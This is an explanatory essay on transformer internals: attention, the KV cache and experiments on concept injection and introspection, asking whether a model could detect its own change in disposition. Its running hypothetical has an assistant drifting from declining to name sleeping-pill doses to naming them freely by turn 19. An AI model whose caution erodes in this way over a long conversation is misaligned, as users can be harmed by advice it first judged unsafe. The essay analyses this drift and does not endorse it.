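# What a transformer would need in order to notice a change in its own state

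## Tokens, layers, attention and the cache

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that extend a text one small piece at a time. Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose a user asks an assistant about sleeping pills. At turn 2 the assistant declines to name a dose and sends the user to a pharmacist. By turn 19 it names doses freely, and at turn 20 the user asks whether it has become less cautious since turn 2.

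The model can draw on three sources of information. The first is the transcript, where any reader can see the difference between the two replies. The second is general knowledge about assistants from training, perhaps including how they tend to behave in long conversations. The third is a cache of numbers from the model's own processing of turn 2, which it reads again whenever it produces a new token. A person who has only the transcript does not have these numbers. Whether the cached numbers could help with the answer depends on what they contain and how the model reads them.

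### From one token to the next

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list has 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2-small and, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), 151,669 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The model has learned a vector for each token on the list, which in GPT-2-small is 768 numbers long. All later computation starts from these vectors, combined with information about each token's position in the text.

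The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2-small has 12, Qwen3-8B has 36, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, a channel that every layer reads from and writes to. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

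Each token position has its own residual stream, which has a different value after each layer. An activation is any vector the model computes at one position and one layer. The model's state at a position, or over a stretch of text, is the set of activations there. "The model's state at turn 2" therefore includes many vectors for each token of that turn, and anyone making a claim about that state needs to specify which layers and positions they mean.

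At the top of the stack, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59 percent, and at 0.1 it rises to 95 percent. The software adds the sampled token to the end of the text at a new position,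 and the model then processes it through the stack.

### Attention

Only attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 in GPT-2-small. Each head has its own learned matrices, so different heads can pick up different information.

Take one head in one layer, and call the residual-stream vector at position $i$ (after a rescaling step) $x_i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get three shorter vectors:

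$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The head matches the query of the current position against the keys of the current and all earlier positions to settle how much weight each position gets. The value is the content that a position passes on when it gets weight. In symbols, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output of the head, are

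$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2-small. The fraction is the same softmax as before, applied to match scores. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the calculation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. Language models add a mask that gives every later position a weight of zero, which is why the sums above stop at $i$.

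We can now follow the token "cautious" from the question at turn 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that queries and keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and that the context has only three positions: "pharmacist" from turn 2, "weather" from turn 11, and "cautious" itself. The dot products are invented.

| Position | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
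| "pharmacist" (turn 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 |
| "weather" (turn 11) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "cautious" (turn 20) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |

The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds the three results, so most of the sum comes from "pharmacist". Another learned matrix brings the sum to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream at "cautious". The feedforward part works on the new total, the next layer's heads compute new queries, keys and values from it, and the process repeats up to the last layer.

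The value that arrived from turn 2 in this example may carry more than the word "pharmacist". The head computed it from the residual stream at "pharmacist" at this layer, and by then the stream already contained information from earlier words. The value could include something about the refusal as a whole, or about the tone of the exchange up to that point. How much it includes is an empirical question, but the architecture sets a limit because a head can only read keys and values from its own layer.

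### What the cache holds

Processing a new token requires the keys and values of all earlier positions. The software stores these in the KV cache, or simply the cache, to avoid recomputing them for every token. The cache holds one key and one value for each earlier position, in every layer and every head. It does not hold the queries, which are not used again once their own position has been processed, or the residual stream from which the heads compute the keys and values.

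GPT-2-small caches 18,432 numbers per token, because each of its 12 layers stores a key and a value, each with 768 numbers across all heads. Larger models store more. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts Llama-3-70B at 0.33 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about 3.3 gigabytes. The smaller and older Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 megabytes per token, because each of its query heads has its own key and value, while in Llama-3-70B eight query heads share one pair. DeepSeek-V2 reduces the cache further, to about 69 kilobytes per token, by storing a compressed vector for each layer instead of full keys and values.

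The entries for turn 2 do not change as the conversation goes on. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, gives a proof, and the idea is short. Add a token $w$ to the end of a text $s$. Before the first layer, the vector at an earlier position $i$ depends only on its own token and its own place in the text, so the newcomer makes no difference to it. In the first layer's attention, the mask gives the newcomer zero weight at position $i$, so each head adds up exactly the same values as before. The rescaling and feedforward steps treat every position separately. Position $i$ therefore leaves the first layer unchanged, enters the second unchanged, and the same reasoning carries it to the top:

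$$h_i^{(\ell)}(s \circ w) = h_i^{(\ell)}(s) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $s \circ w$ is the text with the new token attached. Keys and values are computed from the stream, so they stay the same too. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

A model can only handle a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows that window, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest tokens. If turn 2 has fallen out of the window by turn 20, both its text and its cache entries are gone.

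### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

Engineers divide a model's work into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache for every position in it. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time and adds one position to the cache at each step. The two phases put very different loads on the hardware, and much of the engineering literature is about that difference.

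The model does nearly the same computation in prefill and decode. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes both phases as a single function that takes input tokens and an existing cache and returns the next token and new cache entries. In prefill, the input is the whole prompt and the cache starts empty. In decode, the input is the latest token and the cache holds entries for all earlier tokens. The entries from both phases are kept together, and *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes each new query as attending to all of them, whether they come from the prompt or the generated reply.

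Pakniyat also proves that producing the next token with the cache gives exactly the same scores as running the entire text through the model from scratch, though rounding on real hardware can introduce tiny differences. An undisturbed cache follows entirely from the text and the weights, so an operator can delete it after turn 19 and rebuild it from the transcript when the user comes back. Operators often prefer to keep it, since rebuilding it takes computation. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example of a multi-turn conversation in which reusing the cache from earlier turns saves 54 percent of the computation. Either way, the model at turn 20 can read the same keys and values for turn 2.

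### What can change when the weights do not

The weights, which are the learned matrices and vectors, stay fixed during a conversation. A prompt changes the context and the network's activations, as Jurafsky and Martin put it. So if the assistant in the example really has become less cautious, the change must be in the activations.

The activations from turn 2 stay the same as the conversation continues. Later turns add new positions with their own activations, rather than overwriting a single inner state. Everything earlier in the conversation influences these new activations, including many relaxed turns that had not yet happened at turn 2. "Less cautious" means that the newer activations lead to less guarded replies than the older ones did. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and drift is a gradual change in state or disposition over a conversation while the weights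 stay fixed.

Researchers often measure a disposition with a probe, which is a direction or a simple classifier that estimates a property from activations. To build one for caution, they could record activations at one layer while a model writes a hundred guarded replies and a hundred reckless ones, average each group, and subtract the reckless average from the guarded one. The result is a direction $u$, and the dot product $h \cdot u$ gives a caution score for any new activation $h$. If the score averages 3 over the tokens of turn 2 and 1 over the tokens of turn 19, the disposition has drifted, at least by that measure.

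Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a reading of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model to write a particular sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums, then measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with a vector for aquariums. The alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. A probe score like this shows that a researcher can extract the information from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

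Concept injection, also called steering, adds a vector $c$ that stands for a concept to the residual stream at chosen layers and positions, so that $h$ becomes $h + s\,c$, where $s$ sets the strength. In one example, Lindsey made a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt that contained text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations during a different conversation. The strength needs some tuning because too little may have no visible effect, while very high strengths often make the model produce garbled text.

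In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made their vectors by contrasting prompts such as "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything". They checked the vectors by steering the model while it wrote, and under the cat vector it began to talk about cats unprompted. In their main experiments, they instead added a vector in layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed a first turn whose wording they had already fixed, then removed the vector. From the first altered layer upward, the model had computed its keys and values from a residual stream that the text alone would not have produced. Those keys and values stayed in the cache, where the model could attend to them during the next turn, although the transcript was identical to one without the injection.

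## What a later token can read from earlier activations, and how it could compare them

Because a head reads only its own layer's keys and values, what it can learn about an earlier position depends on what that layer had to work with there. A layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream as it arrives, before adding anything of its own. With layer numbers added and the rescaling step left out, the formulas for them are

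$$k_j^{(\ell)} = h_j^{(\ell-1)} W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = h_j^{(\ell-1)} W_V^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_j^{(\ell-1)}$ is the stream at position $j$ after the previous layer. Whatever layer $\ell$ adds at position $j$ first shows up in the keys and values of layer $\ell+1$. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, put the rule in terms of depth: only the layers above the one that produced a state can read it. Information moves forward to later positions and up to higher layers, and it never moves down.

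### A state that forms at layer 40

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024). Suppose that at turn 2, on the word "pharmacist", a feature that stands for "this reply is cautious" first appears in the output of layer 40.

When the model processes the word "cautious" in the user's question at turn 20, layers 1 to 40 cannot read the feature that formed in layer 40 at "pharmacist". Heads in the remaining 24 layers, 41 to 64, can read it as long as no earlier layer has removed it from the stream at "pharmacist". If a head in layer 41 copies the feature to "cautious", a later token can read that copy only in layer 42 or above. Each transfer between positions uses at least one layer, so a state from layer 40 can go through at most 24 transfers. If a feature forms in layer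 5 instead, 59 layers can read it.

The output of layer 64 never enters the cache, because no layer above it computes keys or values from it. Only the sampled token carries any of its information forward, and the next position starts again at layer 1 with nothing but that token's vector. In the textbook example of "So long and thanks for", sampling "all" leaves no exact record that "the" had a probability of 33 percent. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as discarding everything the final hidden state represented beyond the chosen word. That is accurate for the final vector, but the cache still holds keys and values computed from a similar one, the stream as it entered layer 64 after passing through 63 layers. Layer-64 heads at later positions can read those keys and values.

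A model can also make a result from its late layers available to the early layers at later tokens by writing it down. If the assistant had written at turn 2 that it was being careful because sleeping pills are dangerous in overdose, those words would have entered at layer 1, and every layer at turn 20 could use them. The drawback is that the model has to express the result in tokens.

### How much fits through each route

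Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, so one token carries at most $\log_2 151{,}646 \approx 17.2$ bits. The model's residual vector has 5,120 numbers, which take up 81,920 bits at 16 bits each, about 4,800 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

Ratios like these measure storage and are a poor guide to usable information. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula, in which a vector carries $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$ bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that vary independently and $B$ is the number of levels the model can distinguish in each. If 500 coordinates varied independently and the model could distinguish four levels in each, the vector would carry 1,000 bits, or as much as 58 tokens. Both values are hypothetical, and the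 real ones are hard to measure.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the upper end of how much a model can read from a single vector. They searched for an input vector that would make Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights frozen, reproduce a given text word for word, and they lengthened the text one token at a time until the search failed. On average they reached 1,438 tokens. The vector lowered the model's total prediction loss on the text by about 4,391 bits, which is roughly 7 percent of the 65,536 bits needed to store the vector's 4,096 numbers.

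Even that figure overstates what a vector carries in ordinary processing, because an optimiser had tuned each vector solely to reproduce one text. With one of these vectors at the front of the context, models did moderately worse on multiple-choice tests and almost entirely lost the ability to generate correct answers, even though the context also included the original text. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector steers the model into reciting the text but does not store it in a form the model can use flexibly. A comparison with turn 2 can use only what later layers can read and work with, which may be far less than a vector can hold.

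The cache further limits what later tokens can read, because attention heads read keys and values, not the stream. *Reviser* (2026) gives the widths for Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same dimensions as the coder model. It has 40 query heads but only 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so one layer's values for a token come to 1,024 numbers, a fifth of the width of the stream. If those numbers don't capture a feature, that layer's heads cannot read it at any later position. Another layer may still capture it, since each has its own matrices. Over all 64 layers, the keys and values add up to 131,072 numbers per token, the figure that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists for the similarly shaped Qwen3-32B. That is more than 25 times the width of the stream, though much of it must be repetition, because each layer only adds to what it received.

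### Janus's argument

In a 2025 post on X titled *How information flows through transformers*, the pseudonymous writer Janus disputed the claim that language models cannot, even in principle, introspect on what they computed while reading or writing earlier tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later included a summary of the post in one of the documents they showed their model before asking about injected concepts.

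Janus describes two highways, the residual stream running up through the layers and the keys and values running sideways to later positions. To get from one point in the network to another that is $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, information has to make $n$ moves up and $m$ moves to the right, in any order. The number of possible orders is

$$C(m+n,\, n) = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\; n!}$$

For one layer and two positions this gives $C(3,1) = 3$. The information can cross both positions in the lower layer and then go up, cross one position before going up and the other after, or go up first and cross both in the higher layer. Several moves to the right within one layer are a single attention read that skips the positions in between, so the count respects the layer rule. Two layers and two positions give $C(4,2) = 6$ routes, and ten of each give 184,756. For 64 layers and 1,000 positions,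 the number of routes has 104 digits, which makes it much larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe, the comparison Janus uses.

The argument is enough to refute the claim of impossibility, even if there were only one route from earlier activations to a later token. An attention head at turn 20 can read vectors that the model computed at turn 2, so the model has access to more than the words of the conversation.

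The huge number of paths adds less than it seems to, because all paths that end at the same point end in the same residual vector and share the keys and values along the way. That vector has 5,120 numbers even if 184,756 paths lead into it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the values at each layer have only a fifth of the stream's width, so Janus's claim that values pass forward without a significant loss of dimensions doesn't hold there. It was true of designs in which every query head had its own key and value.

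The existence of a route doesn't show that a model uses it. A head may give turn 2 almost no weight, or copy information unrelated to caution. Janus leaves open how models use these routes in practice, but suggests that the many overlapping paths could interfere and so encode differences between states. The number of paths doesn't support this suggestion. Copies that arrive by different paths are added together, so they produce a difference only if the weights reverse the sign of one of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a related point about the word "second-order", arguing that every transformer layer takes hidden states as input, so taking one as input can't be enough to represent it as a state of one's own.

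### A comparator small enough to check by hand

A circuit that compares turn 2 with turn 20 needs very few parts. Let $u$ be the direction for caution from the earlier probe example, where the score $h \cdot u$ was 3 at turn 2 and 1 in the latest turns. Assume the stream already contains this score when it enters layer 41, both at "pharmacist" and at the present token. Let $w$ be an unused direction at right angles to $u$.

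A head in layer 41 attends to turn 2. Its value matrix extracts the caution score, and its output matrix writes the result along $w$. With the attention weights from the earlier example and caution scores of 3 at "pharmacist", 2 at "weather" and 1 at the present token, the head writes $0.84 \times 3 + 0.04 \times 2 + 0.11 \times 1 \approx 2.7$. The stream at the present token now holds the present score, 1, along $u$ and a copy of the past score, 2.7, along $w$. The scores need separate directions because if the head wrote along $u$, the stream would hold their sum, 3.7, there, and no later layer could split it into past and present parts.

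The feedforward part of layer 41 comes next. One of its neurons computes

$$n = \max(0,\; h \cdot w - h \cdot u - 1)$$

which subtracts the present score from the past one, subtracts a threshold of 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Here it outputs $2.7 - 1 - 1 = 0.7$, and the layer adds 0.7 times a new direction to the stream, one that stands for "less cautious than before". Had both scores been 3, the neuron would have stayed at zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed would respond to a rise in caution. Layers 42 to 64 then have to turn the new direction into an answer such as "yes, somewhat".

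One layer is enough for the subtraction, but the conditions around it are harder to meet. The caution score has to be in the stream at turn 2 below layer 41, and the head's value matrix has to preserve it. The key at "pharmacist" has to make that position easy to find, although the model computed the key long before anyone asked about turn 2. The later layers also need a learned connection between the difference and words about oneself. Training could produce all of this or none of it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines the mechanisms real models use when they report altered activations.

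Attention multiplies a query from the present by a key from the past, but this product doesn't measure how far apart they are. It is large when both factors are large. Suppose the key entry is the past caution score and the query entry is the present one. The product is 3 if caution falls from 3 to 1, 3 if it rises from 1 to 3, and about 3 if it stays at 1.73.

A head can do somewhat better if earlier layers supply extra ingredients. Let the present score be $a$ and a past score $b$, and give the query the entries $(2a, 1)$ and the key the entries $(b, -b^2)$. The product is

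$$2ab - b^2 = a^2 - (a-b)^2$$

and since $a^2$ is the same for every past position, the softmax gives most weight to the position whose score is closest to the present one. This finds the best match. It doesn't show how good the match is, because the weights always add up to 1, and a head with only bad matches to choose from still spreads its full weight over them. To get the distance out, the head would need a further position with a fixed "no match" score to absorb the weight when nothing is close. Subtraction in the feedforward part is simpler.

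### How the comparator fails

Small changes to the numbers are enough to break the toy circuit. The table gives the neuron's output in five cases.

| Case | Past score as copied | Present score as read | Difference | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caution fell, attention mostly on turn 2 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| No change | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caution fell, attention spread over 300 tokens | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
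| Slow drift, attention on the previous turn | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No change, but the formats differ | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

In the third case the head spreads its weight evenly over 300 tokens. Sixty of them belong to turn 2 and have a score of 3, while the other 240 come from later, looser turns and have a score of 1. The head copies the average, 1.4, and the difference stays under the threshold. Long conversations tend to spread a head's weight in this way. If one position's match score is 3 points above all the others, it gets 91 percent of the weight among three positions but only 2 percent among a thousand. To keep its share it would need a much larger lead, which the model would have to have learned to produce.

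Slow drift is hard to detect even when attention is sharp. If caution falls evenly from 3 at turn 2 to 1 at turn 19, it drops by about 0.12 per turn. The neuron responds only to a difference of at least 1, so the head would have to attend nine turns back instead of to the previous turn. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make the neuron respond to these small steps, but also to ordinary variation between sentences. The user's question helps because it names turn 2. Without such a cue, nothing in the circuit determines which earlier state to compare against.

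The false alarm in the last row comes from a mismatch of formats. Each layer has its own matrices, and Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) note in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that these work on different representations. Suppose caution lies along $u$ at layer 41 but has mostly moved to another direction by layer 50, leaving only a fifth of it along $u$. A head in layer 41 correctly copies the past score of 3. A neuron in layer 50 then subtracts the present score, but measures it along $u$ and gets 0.6 instead of 3. Its output indicates a large drop although caution has not changed. Comparing the scores within a single layer avoids this because both come from the same stage of processing. A false alarm is more likely when the past score first travels through intermediate positions and layers, or when the model forms the feature at a different depth in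 a question than in a reply.

Finally, the result can come at too late a layer to be used. A caution feature that first appears at layer 62 leaves layer 63 for the comparison and layer 64 for turning it into words. Something similar happens with two-step questions, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites 2024 work by Biran and colleagues on models that complete the first step too late in the stack to finish the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of those failures.

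The injection experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gives an idea of how many layers can separate a change from a signal of it in a real model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered layers 21 to 42 and measured the model's leaning towards "yes, a concept was injected" at each layer by applying the final scoring step early. The signal appeared only from about layer 48, was strongest around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The model had enough layers to form an answer, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain the drop.

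Writing a longer reply only partly solves the problem. Each new token passes through every layer, so the circuit in layer 41 runs again each time. But its result from the previous token is available only in layer 41 or higher, so layers 1 to 41 of the new token can't use it unless the model has put it into words.

### Sliding windows

Some models save memory by letting a head read only the most recent $W$ positions, counting the current one. Information from further back can still arrive by relay: a token near the edge of the window picks it up in one layer, and a later token reads it from there in the next. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the maximum reach. Each layer adds at most $W-1$ positions, so after $L$ layers the limit is

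$$R_L = L\,(W-1)$$

With 64 layers and a window of 512, a token's dependence can reach back 32,704 positions. They stress that this is only a possible dependence, and that whether useful information is carried that far has to be tested empirically.

They tested it on five models by keeping only the latest 512 positions in the cache. The prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler text and then asked for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four candidates, so guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. One position after the model lost access to the code's own cache entry, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose correctly in 32 percent of trials, Qwen2.5 3B in 47 percent, Llama 3.1 8B in 82 percent, Mistral 7B in 97 percent and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B in 100 percent. When the models instead recomputed the cache from only the last 512 tokens of text, which no longer included the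 code, they did no better than chance. Later cache entries must therefore have held a trace of the code.

The relay weakened with distance. In a harder version, at least 512 filler tokens separated the code from the instruction that identified it, and the code had also left the cache. Muse Glimmer still reached 62.9 percent and Mistral reached 39.9 percent, while the other three models stayed close to chance. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding windows by design, which may be why they learned to relay, but the five models differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

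A secret code is also easier to relay than a caution score. The model only has to keep the correct candidate ahead of three others, whereas a comparator needs the past score to arrive at roughly its original strength. Models that mix windowed and full-attention layers have less need for relays. In Muse Glimmer, every three layers with a 2,048-token window are followed by one that attends to the whole context. In a 64-layer model with that pattern, six of the layers after layer 40 could still read a feature from turn 2 directly.

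### Models that overwrite their memory

Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba keep a fixed-size state that they update at every token, instead of a growing cache. Hybrids combine the two approaches. According to DeLise and Cromelin, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers and keeps full attention at intervals. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the smaller Qwen 3.5 models as hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, which also keep a fixed-size state.

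The simplest update is a running average of the caution score $x_t$:

$$s_t = 0.99\, s_{t-1} + 0.01\, x_t$$

Scores more than 500 tokens old together contribute less than 1 percent of $s_t$. A transformer would still have its cache entries for turn 2, but $s_t$ combines the score from turn 2 with everything that followed into a single number, so no head can retrieve that score separately.

But running averages make a different comparison easy. Suppose there is also a slower average, which uses 0.999 instead of 0.99, and both averages are at 3 when caution drops to 1. Five hundred tokens later, the fast average is at 1.01 and the slow one at 2.21. A neuron that subtracts the fast average from the slow one outputs 1.2, without using attention or having to locate turn 2. The gap shrinks as the slow average catches up, and after 5,000 tokens it has almost disappeared, so such a circuit would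 detect only recent changes. Real state-space layers are more flexible because they can adjust how much they keep depending on the input, but their state still has to hold everything the model may need later.

Fan and colleagues trained models to follow short programs that set, raise and lower variables and include conditional statements. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 82.8 percent right with three variables and 32.1 percent with five. They attribute the drop to the LSTM having to store all the values in one vector. A standard transformer got 33.7 percent with three variables. It could look back at every statement, but computing each update took another layer, and it eventually ran out of layers.

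### Looped models

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces a score. This seems to help when the result of a comparison comes too late to be reported, since later passes can turn that result into a report. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether looping improves self-report. They ran the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, for one to eight loops.

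In one experiment, researchers made vectors for 50 concepts, added a vector during one of the model's loops, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate. The models detected injections more often the closer they were to the last loop. Their accuracy in naming the concept improved only when the injection was in the last loop.

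Early injections were harder to report than later ones, even though they had more processing still ahead of them, so a lack of layers was probably not the main obstacle. The later loops may have diluted the vector, or training may not have rewarded the models for preserving it. The test also involved no earlier state, because the injection took place while the model was answering. Chen and colleagues caution that they studied a single implementation, so the result is weak evidence about looped models in general.

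In their other experiment, the models judged whether a reply was safe or a mathematical answer correct, and linear probes made the same judgements from the activations. With more loops, the models' stated judgements became more accurate and moved closer to the probes' judgements, but part of the gap closed because the probes slowly got worse.

### Feeding hidden states back

Other designs remove the layer rule. Fan and colleagues proposed an early one, the Feedback Transformer, in 2020. It merges the outputs of all layers at a position into one memory vector, and every layer at later positions attends to these vectors. The first layer at the next token can therefore use a result from the top of the stack. On the task with three variables, accuracy rose from 33.7 to 99.1 percent. However, the model has to process text one token at a time, so it loses the parallel training that made transformers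 practical.

Some recent models feed a top-layer state back in as input. Coconut, as *The Weight of Silence* describes it, uses the final hidden state during reasoning as the next input, without choosing a word in between. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the sampled word and combines its vector with the previous token's top-layer state. Their 1-billion-parameter models, which received this feedback only late in training, matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Unlike a recurrent network, which overwrites its state, this model keeps the earlier states in the cache and also returns the latest one to the bottom layer.

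Tirosh and colleagues built a model called LIFT that feeds back up to 1,024 of its own next-token probabilities. To allow parallel training, they took these probabilities from another, already trained model. One test was to apply a series of rearrangements to five objects and give the final order, which requires keeping track of a changing state. A two-layer LIFT got every 12-step case right, even when the model that had supplied the probabilities scored 3 percent.

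In the toy circuit, this kind of feedback would send a verdict as a vector from layer 63 to layer 1 of the next token, where the rest of the stack could process it. The experiments measured prediction, reasoning and state tracking. They show that a model can learn to use such a channel, but not whether it would use the channel to report on itself.

With feedback, prefill and decode are also no longer equivalent. In its ordinary mode, the full-bandwidth transformer processes the prompt from plain token vectors and adds the fed-back state only for tokens it generates. The same sentence therefore produces different cache entries depending on whether the model generated it or read it in the prompt. If an operator deleted the cache after turn 19 and rebuilt it from the transcript in a single pass, the entries for the assistant's own replies would differ from the originals.

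## Whether the cache holds anything that the text does not

In a standard transformer, which has no such feedback, the rebuilt entries would match the originals. Anyone with the weights and the full text can recompute the cached numbers from turn 2, so the cache holds no facts about that turn that the text and the weights don't determine. The cache can still save the model from deriving facts about turn 2 that most readers of the transcript couldn't derive at all.

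### The replay argument

Let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be the tokens of the conversation so far and $\theta$ the weights. Nothing but the tokens, their order and the weights goes into the computation, so the cache is a function of the tokens:

$$C_n = F_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

The tokens here are the complete sequence, including the operator's instructions at the start, the markers between turns and any reasoning that the provider hides from the user. Pakniyat writes the same fact as a recursion, $C_{n+1} = \varphi(C_n, t_{n+1})$, in which the old cache and the new token determine the new cache.

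The only random step is when the software samples a token. In the textbook example, "all" had a probability of 44 percent. The software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick "all" if the number is below 0.44. Draws of 0.02 and 0.43 both lead to "all", and neither number enters the network. Temperature also affects only the choice of token, so a reply sampled at temperature 0.5 leaves the same cache as an identical reply sampled at 1.

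An operator who rebuilds the cache after turn 19 therefore gets back the same cache and the same probabilities for every possible reply at turn 20. The cache also doesn't depend on who wrote the text. It would be the same if a person, rather than the model, had written the refusal in the assistant's turn. The blog post *Notes on Transformer Consciousness* applies this point to the model's individual parts, arguing that no attention block or feedforward part has information about whether the model is generating a text or reading it. The post also speculates about conscious experience, but the argument about the cache doesn't depend on that.

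The cache cannot hold a random choice that the model never wrote down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that a chat agent with only a public transcript cannot keep a fixed secret that the transcript does not determine. Suppose a user asks the assistant to think of a word, and it answers that it has one. The cache may hold features for "piano" and "river", with "piano" the stronger, but every copy of the model that reads the same text has the same mixture, so the model has not picked one at random. The paper proposes a private working memory, where the agent writes down the word out of the other player's sight. To check whether such an agent keeps its secret, the researchers branch off from the game while the transcript still allows several words and ask the agent to reveal its word. A consistent agent affirms its own word and rejects the alternatives.

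### Whether different texts can leave the same state

The replay argument goes from text to state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) goes the other way, proving that, with probability one, different prompts leave a transformer in different states at the last token. "Injective" in the title means that different inputs always give different outputs.

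This is surprising because some parts of a transformer lose information. The rescaling step, for instance, gives practically the same output for a vector and its double. But the possible input texts are few compared with all the vectors a layer could receive, so a part can give the same output for many vectors without doing so for any two that come from real token sequences.

The proof fixes two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights:

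$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

If every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then so is $D$, which must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. $D$ is not zero everywhere, because some setting of the weights separates the prompts. For example, a head at the last position can be made to attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. The weights where $D$ is zero therefore have no volume, and a random initialisation avoids them with probability one. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. The theorem covers any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

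Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for exceptions in trained models by comparing the states of about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, and found no matches. They counted two states as equal if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs and no matches. Storing the weights at only 4 or 8 bits per number produced no matches either.

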